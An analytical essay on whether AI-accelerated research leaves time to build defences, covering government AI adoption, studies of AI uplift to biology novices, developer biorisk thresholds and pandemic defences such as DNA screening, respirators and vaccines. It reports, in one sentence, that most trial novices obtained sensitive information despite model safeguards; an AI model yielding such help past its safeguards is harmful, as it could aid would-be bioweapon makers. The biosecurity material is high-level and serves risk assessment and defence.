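Suppose very capable AI arrives in five years and then makes research ten times as fast. A threat that is 30 years away at today's pace would still need 25 years' worth of research at that point, so it would arrive in year 7.5. Suppose the defence needs ten years of research at today's pace. If people start now, they will have half of it left when AI arrives, and finishing it will take six months. If they wait until AI arrives, the whole project will take a year, so the defence will be ready only six months later than if they had started now.

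The outcome is different if the research is already finished and only a five-year construction programme remains. People who start now finish in year 5, two and a half years before the threat arrives, while those who wait until year 5 finish in year 10, two and a half years after it. Each year of waiting delays completion by a full year, because AI cannot make up the lost time.

This is one of the conditions under which MacAskill and Moorhouse think preparation cannot wait. New institutions and treaties can take years to negotiate, even with superintelligent help. People also need time to learn, and if humans are still making the important decisions, those decisions will depend partly on what they already know. Because terms of office last for years, voters and company boards may choose leaders long before anyone knows what those leaders will have to decide.

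Some threats may arrive too early for more capable AI to help counter them. If a small group used an early AI system to take over a government, the group would also control the more capable systems that came later, so nobody else could use them to undo the takeover.

Other opportunities to prepare end before the threat arrives. Governments are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, which could affect how large a drone army countries later feel free to build. MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win the race to superintelligence. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future power and resources to a 20% chance of getting it all, so both could gain by promising to share. Once one of them has superintelligence, it has no reason to make that promise.

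They think nanotechnology can mostly wait because they expect it late in the technology explosion, though they would still like a few people to develop expertise in it. I would be less willing to wait if the defence involves a treaty. At ten times today's pace, a technology that is 60 years of research away arrives in six years, so a treaty that takes seven years would come too late even if talks began when the acceleration did.

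The reply would be stronger if AI could shorten F itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that it might, by helping rivals find acceptable deals and by checking compliance without exposing secrets. One of their examples is biological weapons. All the major countries would probably prefer that nobody developed them, but a ban is very hard to verify. AI inspectors that both sides trusted could provide the verification that negotiators left out of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. But each government would first have to confirm that the inspectors were not spying for the other, which could take years of testing.

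People can also do the slow work early and leave only the last step for later. In their paper on the intelligence explosion, Chan and colleagues argue that legal, institutional and physical safeguards would come too late if governments started work on them only after dangerous capabilities had arrived. They recommend preparing measures in advance and activating them as evidence emerges. For example, a legislature could pass emergency powers now that take effect only if AI progress crosses a stated threshold, so that the debate happens while there is still plenty of time for it.

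### How fast governments are adopting AI

To get through more work in less time, officials need to be using AI before the acceleration begins. Vaintrob (2025) argued in *The AI Adoption Gap* that the US government was falling behind private companies in adopting AI and would probably fall further behind. Agencies need time to train staff, vet new hires and update sensitive computer systems. She also pointed out that a constant delay becomes more serious as AI progress speeds up. If progress were ten times faster than today, a government two years behind the best systems would be behind by twenty years of progress at today's pace.

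The gap in individual use has since closed. Makridis's *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector* reports Gallup surveys in which 43% of US public-sector employees used AI at least a few times a year in late 2025, up from 17% in mid-2023. The private-sector figure was 41%. This comparison overstates government's relative adoption, because a smaller share of private-sector workers have desk jobs. Private-sector workers were also more likely to use AI several times a week (25% against 21%) and to say their organisation had a clear plan for it (53% against 37%). A Hoover Institution survey of civil servants in twelve states found lower use, with one in four using generative AI for work.

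Officials' use of AI is a poor guide to how fast their government can act. ITIF (2026) reports that in a ten-country survey sponsored by Google, more than 70% of public servants used AI, but only 18% thought their governments used it effectively. An official who drafts emails with a chatbot may save an hour a day without speeding up any treaty or vaccine contract.

The evidence on whole agencies is more mixed. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), US federal agencies listed more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, 69% more than the year before, although clearer reporting rules probably account for some of the increase. Nearly 60% of the uses with a reported stage of development were still pilots or had not reached deployment. Agencies also start planning their budgets about eighteen months before the financial year begins, so they have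 to guess what AI will be able to do by then.

Some officials hope to speed up rule-making with AI. ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation had used it to draft an aviation rule, which was still unpublished at the time. Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, writes that department officials apparently believe AI can do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. If AI saved 80% to 90% of the total time, rules could appear five to ten times as fast. But if drafting takes a quarter of the time and consultation, review and lawsuits take the rest, instant drafts would make the process only a third faster. Careless drafts could slow it down by giving opponents more to challenge in court.

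The US Department of Defense shows how an organisation can adopt AI faster than it sets up oversight. Its January 2026 strategy puts speed first, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the Government Accountability Office, the federal auditor. The office that must ensure the military uses AI responsibly had filled three of its ten posts by February, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), which covers the same audit. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were unfinished. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025.

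Adoption may not keep rising smoothly either. ExecutiveGov's *Agencies Urged to Manage AI Costs as Pricing Deals Expire* reports that GAO's chief scientist expects federal AI use to slow for eight to ten months as AI companies' introductory discounts run out. This is a small obstacle compared with those that treaties face, and agencies could remove it by spending more.

On balance, these records suggest that AI will speed up the paperwork in F well before it speeds up hiring, budgeting or ratification. None of them measures how much faster governments have reached important decisions, if at all, which is an input the slack model requires.

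Vaintrob worries that if agencies are slow to adopt AI now, a crisis will later force them to rush to install powerful systems with little testing. She suggests preparing emergency teams of AI experts whom agencies could borrow at short notice. Somebody would have to recruit those experts and get them security clearances before the crisis, because AI is unlikely to speed up background checks much at an agency that has not yet adopted it.

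## Engineered pandemics and what AI has changed so far

An engineered pandemic starts with a pathogen that people have made or altered, whether they release it deliberately or by accident. Such pathogens are the clearest candidates for a Type-1 vulnerability. Researchers also have some direct evidence of how AI affects this danger, because they can give people harmless laboratory work and compare those who have AI with those who don't.

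AI could add to the danger by giving many more people the abilities that expert biologists already have, or by letting experts do things that nobody can do today. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), which summarises a meeting of more than fifty specialists, calls the first lowering barriers and the second raising the ceiling. In the earlier formula for expected deaths, lower barriers raise N, the number of capable actors, and a higher ceiling raises the deaths per incident.

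Lowering the barriers to engineering a pandemic requires no new discoveries, so it could make a pandemic more likely even if biological research went no faster than it does now. Faster research matters most for raising the ceiling on potential harm, because that does require discoveries, such as those that would let someone build mirror life (organisms made of mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules).

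General assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude mainly make biology easier for people with little training. They explain published science in plain language and suggest why an experiment failed, which helps beginners more than specialists, who already know most of it. Biological design tools, which are AI models trained on data such as genetic sequences or protein structures, mainly extend what experts can do. They predict how a molecule will behave or propose new molecules, but they are of little use to someone who can't judge a design or make it in a laboratory.

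AI agents that can run other software connect the two. An agent can prepare data for a design tool, run the tool and explain the results, so the user needs less training. Live Science's *AI-written code can beat humans at biomedical analysis, some studies find* describes a harmless example, in which a graduate student and a high-school student used language models to write code that predicts premature birth. Their results matched those of expert teams, and in one case beat them. The Federation of American Scientists reports that combining tools this way makes it hard to judge the risk by testing one model at a time.

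### Tests of knowledge

Deliberately starting a pandemic would require knowledge, hands-on laboratory skill, materials and intent. The evidence that AI has lowered a barrier is strongest for knowledge. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026).

AI can also give novices much of this knowledge. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) tested novices on difficult biology problems that they solved on a computer, with up to thirteen hours for the longest. Those with large language models (LLMs) were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with LLMs beat experts who had only the internet. Nearly 90% of the participants said they had little difficulty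 getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

The models often scored higher on their own than novices did when using them, so the novices were not making full use of the models. That gap could narrow as people get used to working with AI. But all of these tests were done on a computer, and an answer that gets full marks there may be of little use to someone who has never handled living cells.

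### A trial in a real laboratory

The best evidence on hands-on skill comes from a randomised trial by Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. From June to August 2025, participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted five tasks that together model how scientists produce a virus from a known genetic sequence.

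Seventy-six randomly chosen participants could use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with LLMs did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily produce. More people with LLMs succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. They also tended to get further through the procedures, even when they didn't finish.

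After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that LLMs made success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes effects ranging from lowering the success rate by about a quarter to more than doubling it.

In the earlier table of Type-1 risks, 10,000 people capable of causing a pandemic produced a yearly risk of 1%. If the 1.4-fold estimate is right and AI increases the number of capable people by the same factor, that risk would rise to 1.4%, or to 2.6% at the top of the interval. This increase would matter, but it is much smaller than those from the tenfold steps in the table.

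Before the trial, biologists and experienced forecasters expected 27% of the LLM group and 12% of the internet group to complete the core tasks. They overestimated the effect of AI and underestimated how hard the work was for both groups.

So few participants succeeded that one or two lucky ones could have changed the headline result, as Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out. Hong and colleagues calculate that if LLMs had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect, such as near-certain success for anyone with a chatbot, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

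The trial was easier than what an attacker would face in some ways and harder in others. The organisers supplied the laboratory and the materials, simplified some of the tasks and did not ask anyone to combine them into a complete project. But participants had only eight weeks, and they could not work at home or ask anyone for help. Many also made limited use of the models. Forty per cent of the LLM group never uploaded a picture for the AI to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

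### The sceptics and the claim that the trial is out of date

Sceptics think laboratory biology depends on tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by practice and can't easily put into words. They take the trial to show that a chatbot can't turn someone into a virologist. Some biologists go further, according to War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*. They think designing viruses is so hard that AI will add nothing to what the best humans can do, and that even governments would struggle to assemble the expertise to produce one. The article criticises Claus Wilke and David Bellamy, who both have experience of AI and of designing synthetic viruses, for being too dismissive of the danger.

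People who consider the trial outdated reply that the models gave bad advice in 2025 and give better advice now. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They focused on one task that began with planning on a computer, where an LLM should have been most useful.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people in the LLM group had a plan for this task that could have worked. Twelve of them succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on stage was as high as 41%. Hong and colleagues had recorded that 56 people requested the right materials, which implied a success rate of only 21% and made the laboratory work look like the main obstacle. But many of those 56 had also requested wrong materials and then used them.

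If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a workable plan, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who spotted a bad plan may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Better advice alone might still have noticeably increased the number who completed the task, although it would have helped with only one of the three core tasks.

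Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*, Anthropic says that Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the trial, could not meaningfully help a skilled person with dangerous biological research, but that its newer models can do far more complex scientific work.

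This reply is a good reason not to apply the 2025 result to 2026 models. But it doesn't show that the newer models would help novices much more, because nobody has published a comparable trial of them. Results from computer-based tests were already alarming before the 2025 trial, and they poorly predicted what people could do in a laboratory.

Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety told The Irish Times (2026) that he expected biology to have a "Mythos moment" within a year, comparing it to the alarm over the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. But SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), published in December, described OpenAI's latest flagship model as highly capable in biology but not a distinct step change from earlier models. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, also took part in the reanalysis of the trial, so it was not inclined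 to dismiss the danger.

Trials will probably always lag behind the models. In METR's account, a researcher who worked on the trial writes that companies released four leading models while it was running, and that preparing it took four people more than a year. He recommends running such trials about twice a year, at a cost similar to this one's $1.9 million. If AI progress speeds up and trials do not, governments will have to rely on results for models further and further behind the latest ones. He also advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are necessary, because recent filters probably took months to develop.

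### Materials and intent

The trial gave participants all the materials they needed, so it did not test whether AI makes materials easier to get. War on the Rocks argues that AI won't let anyone manufacture a virus without access to the biological supply chain. If that is right, suppliers can still stop people whom AI has helped with the science. This barrier depends on how well suppliers check their customers, so it could remain strong even as AI improves. The United States recently tightened its rules on ordering synthetic DNA, as Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI* notes.

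A lack of intent may explain why biological attacks are so rare. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the researcher David Manheim says that most people don't want to commit terrorism. Those who do rarely have the expertise and resources to build a biological weapon. Dario Amodei of Anthropic fears that AI will give malicious people of ordinary ability the skills they lack.

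By spreading the skill needed to start a pandemic, AI could raise the risk even if it makes nobody more malicious, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose one person in a million would start a pandemic if they could, and one in 100,000 has the skill. If willingness and skill are unrelated, a world of eight billion people contains on average 0.08 people with both, so probably none. If AI gave the skill to one person in 1,000, the average would be eight. The real numbers are unknown, and experts may be less willing than other people. If they are, spreading the skill would raise the total by an even larger factor.

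Some evidence suggests that violent groups will use whatever AI they can get. The Irish Times cites University of Cambridge research that found militants of Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria, had used several chatbots, including for work on explosives. That shows intent to use AI for weapons, though making explosives requires far less biological knowledge than engineering a pandemic.

Anthropic's records of misuse are harder to interpret. In September 2026 it reported finding about 35 potentially worrying biological research projects in 30 days of activity on its models. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that the five cases Anthropic detailed involved working scientists, and that the company could not tell whether they intended harm. Some had disguised their location or the purpose of their research. Business Standard's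 *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* reports that in one case, filters had kept the user away from Anthropic's more capable models, and the company judged that AI had given only limited help.

These cases suggest that experts may be among the first people to get dangerous help from AI, but the trial studied beginners. Experts already have the hands-on skill and often the materials, so their intent matters more. METR's author calls for trials of whether AI helps teams of experts create new weapons, but expects them to be much harder to run, partly because success is hard to define for something nobody has done before.

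Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* says there is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project by itself, bought materials for one or done unsupervised experiments to make a dangerous pathogen. It says agents pose a more immediate danger by making planning and troubleshooting easier for people who already have harmful aims.

### New biological designs

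The clearest sign that AI is expanding what biologists can make comes from viruses that infect only bacteria. In work first reported in 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI models called Evo 1 and Evo 2 to write the complete genomes, or genetic instructions, for such viruses. When the researchers made the designs, sixteen produced viruses that infected and killed bacteria. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes this as the first time generative AI had helped to compose a complete, functional genome.

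The viruses pose no direct danger to people, and viruses of this kind can be used to treat bacterial infections. The experiment shows that AI can produce a complete, working virus, whereas earlier tools mostly proposed single proteins. But the conditions were favourable for AI because bacteria multiply within hours, so the researchers could quickly see which designs worked. There is no comparably quick way to learn how a new virus would spread among people.

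A War on the Rocks author who works on AI and on how viruses jump between species thinks AI already beats experts at certain design tasks and can help moderately skilled people alter existing viruses, but can't invent new ones from scratch. He therefore thinks the best protection for now is the ability to stop pandemics of known viruses. However, according to a summary of an event by the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, quoted in Homeland Security Newswire's news digest, AI can already design novel biological threats. Part of the disagreement may be about whether an altered virus counts as novel.

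Steph Guerra, lead author of a RAND report on AI-enabled biological weapons, thinks most dangerous thresholds are still ahead, but she told Axios that capabilities were advancing very fast (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*). She is particularly concerned about freely available design tools and data, because pharmaceutical companies already restrict access to much of their own.

### The developers' thresholds

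AI companies set capability thresholds at which they add safeguards. OpenAI calls a model's biological capability "High" if it could give meaningful help to novices with basic training who want to create biological or chemical threats. In June 2025, OpenAI expected its next models to reach this threshold (Jackson, 2025, *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Create Bioweapons*). A month earlier, Anthropic had introduced extra protections for Claude Opus 4 because of similar concerns.

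The companies were therefore preparing for serious novice uplift at about the time the Active Site trial failed to find it. That doesn't make the precautions a mistake, because the companies had to decide before anybody had the trial's results, relying mostly on computer tests. Adding protections too late could also do far more harm than adding them too early.

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biological research, only to approved organisations. It rated the model High in biology and chemistry, one level below Critical, the top of its scale. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), citing OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), reports that the model exceeded the indicative level for High on three of four tests, after OpenAI adjusted for questions the model refused to answer.

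The adjustment matters because GPT-Rosalind-6 is the same underlying model as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's main model at the time, with looser limits on what it will answer. On a test of hazardous biological knowledge, GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 78.3% and Astra 63.3%. A public model's low score can reflect refusals as much as a lack of knowledge. OpenAI also cautions that these tests measure particular abilities and can't establish how much biological harm a model could do.

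Anthropic's separate threshold for help with developing novel biological and chemical weapons is closer to a test of the ceiling. In 2026 Anthropic judged that its models had not reached this threshold. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) records that it also updated the threshold that year, so judgements from before and after the change may not be directly comparable.

If these decisions are right, the leading models might help novices with known threats but can't yet enable new kinds of weapon. But the companies are judging their own products. A lower rating can make a model easier to sell, while a higher one can advertise its capabilities. Independent testers such as SecureBio provide a check, but they depend on the companies for access to models before release.

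### Whether AI has sped up biological research

AI has greatly shortened some of the work that biologists do on computers. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 copies of Claude had searched more than 200,000 enzymes in 21 hours and found a previously uncharacterised system in viruses that infect bacteria. RedState's *Anthropic Warned AI Could Kill Us All* (2026) reports the company's estimate that the search would have taken an expert weeks or months. Human scientists then did the laboratory work to confirm that the system exists, but nobody yet knows what it does.

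RedState also reports that a Stanford team had already identified a system with some similarities to this one. Even if Anthropic's estimate is right, the search is only one stage of a research project, so speeding it up can save at most the time that stage used to take (Amdahl's law).

AI can save more time if it reduces the number of failed experiments. War on the Rocks reports that the biggest recent improvement in designing proteins that bind to a chosen target has been in the share of designs that work, rather than in the quality of the best ones. Researchers who need to make and test fewer designs can finish sooner and spend less. That helps drug developers, and it could equally help a small group with few resources.

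There is little evidence that AI speeds up laboratory work itself. In the Active Site trial, participants with LLMs successfully grew cells about six days sooner on average, a substantial saving in an eight-week trial. Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in speed for the other tasks or for the core sequence. The participants were beginners, so much of the saving may have come from learning the basics faster, which would not help a professional.

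Professionals so far seem to see little benefit from AI in the wet lab, where people handle cells and chemicals. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* cites a spring 2026 survey of 300 industry leaders by the Pistoia Alliance, a life sciences group. In the survey, 54% saw AI delivering value in regulatory submissions and reporting, 21% in research analysis, 13% in automating workflows and experiments, and only 1% in the wet lab. The survey collected opinions rather than measuring time savings, and it took place before several of the models described above came out.

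AI's ideas have not clearly sped up science either. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated ideas that language models had generated from the scientists' own papers. Models that reason before answering produced a wider range of ideas than other models, but no model proposed without prompting that an effect might not exist. Such hypotheses can save other researchers from pursuing dead ends. Evans concludes that today's AI is still a collaborator that benefits from human judgement.

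The slow physical steps may change next. Anthropic has built a laboratory to develop Claude's ability to direct robots through biological experiments, though the company describes this work as very early. Dnews' *Η Anthropic προειδοποιεί για τα βιολογικά όπλα της AI* reports that Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of life sciences, told Reuters that the final test in biology still takes place in a real laboratory and will for some time.

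Developers are also starting to measure whether AI could make some experiments unnecessary. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an OpenAI test in which a model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. The test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model can't have read the answers. Researchers could use a model that predicted well to decide which experiments to skip. Twenty-one results are too few to show whether a model can predict results reliably, but a larger test would give earlier warning that biology is speeding up than waiting for the discoveries themselves.

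## Pandemic defences and how long they take

Suppliers can help prevent an engineered pandemic by refusing to sell dangerous DNA. If an outbreak starts, laboratories can detect it early, respirators and clean air can slow its spread, and vaccines and drugs can protect people. Some of these defences are ready within days if somebody has already paid for them, while others take years to create. A few weeks' delay matters a great deal because outbreaks grow exponentially.

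Suppose cases double every five days, which is close to some early estimates for COVID-19. They would grow about 1,000-fold in 50 days and about a million-fold in 100 days, so 100 cases would become about 100 million. Real outbreaks slow down before then because people stay at home or become immune, so the table applies only until growth slows.

| Doubling time | Growth in 50 days | Growth in 100 days |
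|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 1,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold |
| 7 days | 140-fold | 20,000-fold |
| 10 days | 32-fold | 1,000-fold |
| 20 days | 6-fold | 32-fold |

If masks and other measures stretched the doubling time from five days to ten, cases would grow a thousandfold in 100 days instead of a millionfold. Having a vaccine 50 days sooner would reduce growth by the same factor.

### Prevention: screening orders for DNA

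Laboratories that need a particular gene usually order it from a company that makes DNA. Companies that screen their orders compare each sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and check that the customer has a legitimate use for it.

Rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA have taken a long time to develop. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) starts its history in 2002, when researchers made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Private organisations wrote screening software in the mid-2000s, and companies used it voluntarily. In April 2024 the White House required recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy from companies that screen, according to the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office. A year later, President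 Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace those rules.

The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, fifteen months after the deadline in the president's order. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its terms. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must:

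- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified
- verify their customers
- report suspicious orders
- keep records for at least eight years

New benchtop machines may run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for further funding for up to five years.

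The policy takes full effect in October 2027, 25 years after the poliovirus experiment. Even then, privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals will be free to buy from suppliers that do no screening. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, points out that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王方, 2026) cites a report in *Science* in which biosecurity experts call the policy a real but limited improvement. Drew Endy of Stanford University notes that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money to do it. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries about benchtop machines that laboratories already own, since the policy encourages manufacturers to buy them back but does not require it.

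Congress could extend screening to every buyer. In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which would direct the Secretary of Commerce to regulate the security of DNA synthesis. The House of Representatives has a similar bill. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports on a June letter in which scientists, national security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening. NTI wants Congress to pass a combined bill early in its next term and give the Commerce Department a year to write the rules, so binding rules for the whole US market are unlikely before 2028.

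The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025 as part of its European Biotech Act. The proposal needs approval from the European Parliament and national governments before it becomes law, which usually takes well over a year. In guidance published in October 2024, the United Kingdom asked suppliers to screen orders and customers, but the guidance is not legally binding. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that US rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want to keep their American customers.

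*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out what the funder Sentinel Bio hopes to see by 2030. More than 80% of suppliers would screen both orders and customers, and 90% would recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90% applied only to suppliers that screen, a dangerous order sent to a randomly chosen supplier would have about a 72% chance of being caught. A buyer who knew which suppliers to avoid would be far less likely to be caught, so Sentinel Bio also wants buyers to stay unsure which suppliers those are.

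AI can speed up improvements to screening software. According to the Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, a 2025 study found that AI-designed sequences exposed gaps in screening, and companies shipped fixes before the study was published. AI does much less to shorten the years governments spend deciding who must use the software.

### Detection

Somebody has to notice an outbreak before anyone can respond to it. Doctors in Wuhan recognised an unusual cluster of pneumonia cases in late December 2019, when the virus that causes COVID-19 had probably been spreading for at least a month. A pathogen with a long incubation period or flu-like symptoms could spread unnoticed for longer.

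Routine laboratory tests look for particular pathogens, so they can miss a new one. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as sewage from a city or an aircraft, and can in principle detect a pathogen that nobody was looking for. But very little of the material in sewage comes from any one virus, so sequencing may detect a new virus only after many people have caught it.

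If cases double every five days, making such a system sensitive enough to detect an outbreak at a tenth of the size gives only about 17 days' more warning. Returning results in three days instead of ten saves another week, during which cases would have multiplied by 2.6.

AI can help interpret the results. The start-up Radical Numerics claims that its model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection (*Wired*, linked in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*). But people still have to collect samples and take them to a laboratory, and a city without a monitoring programme has to fund one and hire staff. Developers of diagnostic tests also need samples of the pathogen, and the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) calls access to them a major bottleneck.

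### Respirators

An N95 respirator is a close-fitting mask that filters out at least 95% of airborne particles, even of the size hardest to catch. Some air leaks in around the edges, so US workplace regulators assume a well-fitted one reduces the wearer's exposure only tenfold. It works the same way whether the particles carry flu, COVID-19 or a virus that nobody has seen before.

The evidence from practice is weaker than the evidence from filtration tests, largely because people don't wear masks all the time. In Bangladesh, Jason Abaluck and colleagues ran a large randomised trial in which mask promotion raised the share of people wearing masks from 13% to 42%, and symptomatic COVID-19 infections fell by about 9%. Trials that compared respirators with surgical masks among health workers mostly found small or uncertain differences, but many of those workers could have been infected at home.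 In a pandemic that killed a large share of the people it infected, people would probably wear respirators far more consistently than people did in these trials.

Respirators are cheap, but factories can't make them quickly enough once a pandemic has begun. In early 2020, 3M took about two months to double its output of N95s. Infections that double every five days would multiply about 4,000-fold in that time. AI could help companies plan production, but they would still need machines and filter material.

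Governments can avoid the delay by buying respirators in advance. In early 2020 the US national stockpile held about 12 million N95s, while the government estimated that a severe pandemic would require 3.5 billion. By January 2022 the stockpile had about 750 million, and the government then gave away 400 million of them. That left about one for each US resident, or a tenth of the estimated need. N95s typically have a shelf life of about five years, so those bought in 2020 and 2021 have expired or soon will.

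Reusable respirators made of rubber or silicone cost around $30 and last for years with replacement filters. Buying one for each of 50 million essential workers would cost about $1.5 billion. If these were already in storage, the lead time would be the time needed to hand them out and teach people to fit them.

### Cleaner indoor air

People mostly catch airborne diseases indoors. If an infected person breathes out virus at a steady rate, and the air in the room is well mixed, the amount of virus in each cubic metre eventually settles at:

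concentration = E / (V × a)

Here E is the amount of virus the infected person releases per hour, V is the volume of the room, and a is the number of times per hour that clean air replaces the room's air. Filters and germicidal light remove or inactivate the virus without bringing in fresh air, so engineers convert their effect into equivalent air changes. Raising a from two to ten cuts the concentration by 80%. This gives less protection to someone face to face with the infected person, who breathes in virus before it has mixed with the rest of the air.

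There is good evidence that filters remove viruses from the air. On a COVID-19 ward at Addenbrooke's Hospital in Cambridge, Andrew Conway Morris and colleagues found the virus in the air on all five days they tested before switching on air cleaners, and on none of the five days when the cleaners were running. It is less clear how many infections this prevents. A small randomised trial of portable filters in Australian nursing homes did not find a statistically significant reduction in respiratory infections. The filters were in residents' bedrooms, so they could not protect people in the dining room.

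Far-UVC is ultraviolet light with a wavelength of about 222 nanometres. It damages viruses and bacteria, but the outermost layers of the skin and eyes absorb most of it before it reaches living cells, so lamps can stay on while people are in the room. In a room-sized test chamber, Ewan Eadie and colleagues found that far-UVC reduced airborne bacteria by 98%. This was equivalent to 184 extra air changes an hour, whereas ordinary ventilation provides only a few.

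Nobody has yet shown benefits on that scale in daily life. A trial of an older type of germicidal ultraviolet lamp in South Australian nursing homes found about 9% fewer respiratory infections, a difference that could be due to chance. Far-UVC also produces ozone, which irritates the lungs, and researchers have little data on how decades of exposure affect people's eyes.

A portable air filter for a large room costs about $250 and a small far-UVC lamp about $500. Two filters for each of roughly three million American classrooms would cost about $1.5 billion, plus electricity and replacement filters. Few buildings have far-UVC lamps, and the industry that makes them is still too small to supply millions of buildings quickly.

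Writing rules on air quality need not take long. ASHRAE, the main professional society for ventilation engineers, published a standard for controlling infectious aerosols in July 2023, after about half a year of work. But the standard is voluntary unless a government adopts it, and contractors have to install the equipment one building at a time. AI robots might eventually do that work. Until then, faster research will barely speed it up, but people can finish it before they know which pathogen they will face.

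### How long the first COVID-19 vaccines took

Scientists usually can't develop a vaccine until they have identified the pathogen. Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020. The table shows how long each later stage took for Moderna's vaccine, except for the last row, which covers all COVID-19 vaccines.

| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 11 to 13 January 2020 | 2 days |
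| Making and checking doses for the first trial | 13 January to 16 March | 63 days |
| Early trials | 16 March to 27 July | 133 days |
| Main trial, up to the first results | 27 July to 16 November | 112 days |
| Final data and US authorisation | 16 November to 18 December | 32 days |
| Manufacture and delivery, until half the world's people had a first dose | 18 December to early November 2021 | About 320 days |

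The Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine was slightly faster. British regulators authorised it on 2 December 2020, 326 days after the genome came out, and a hospital in Coventry gave the first dose outside a trial six days later.

Design took two of the 342 days between the publication of the virus's genome and the authorisation of Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine, so an AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved less than 1% of the time. Design was this quick because scientists had spent years studying related coronaviruses and already knew which protein to target. AI could save far more time on some other diseases, such as HIV, where design is the main obstacle and researchers have been trying to make a vaccine for about forty years.

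The main trial had two delays that better analysis could not remove. Participants received two doses four weeks apart, and Moderna began counting infections two weeks after the second, so nobody could contribute to the result until six weeks after their first dose. The company then had to wait for enough of its 30,000 volunteers to fall ill. The first analysis came after 95 cases, 90 of them among people who had received a placebo. AI might have shortened this second delay by helping Moderna run the trial in places where infections were about to rise.

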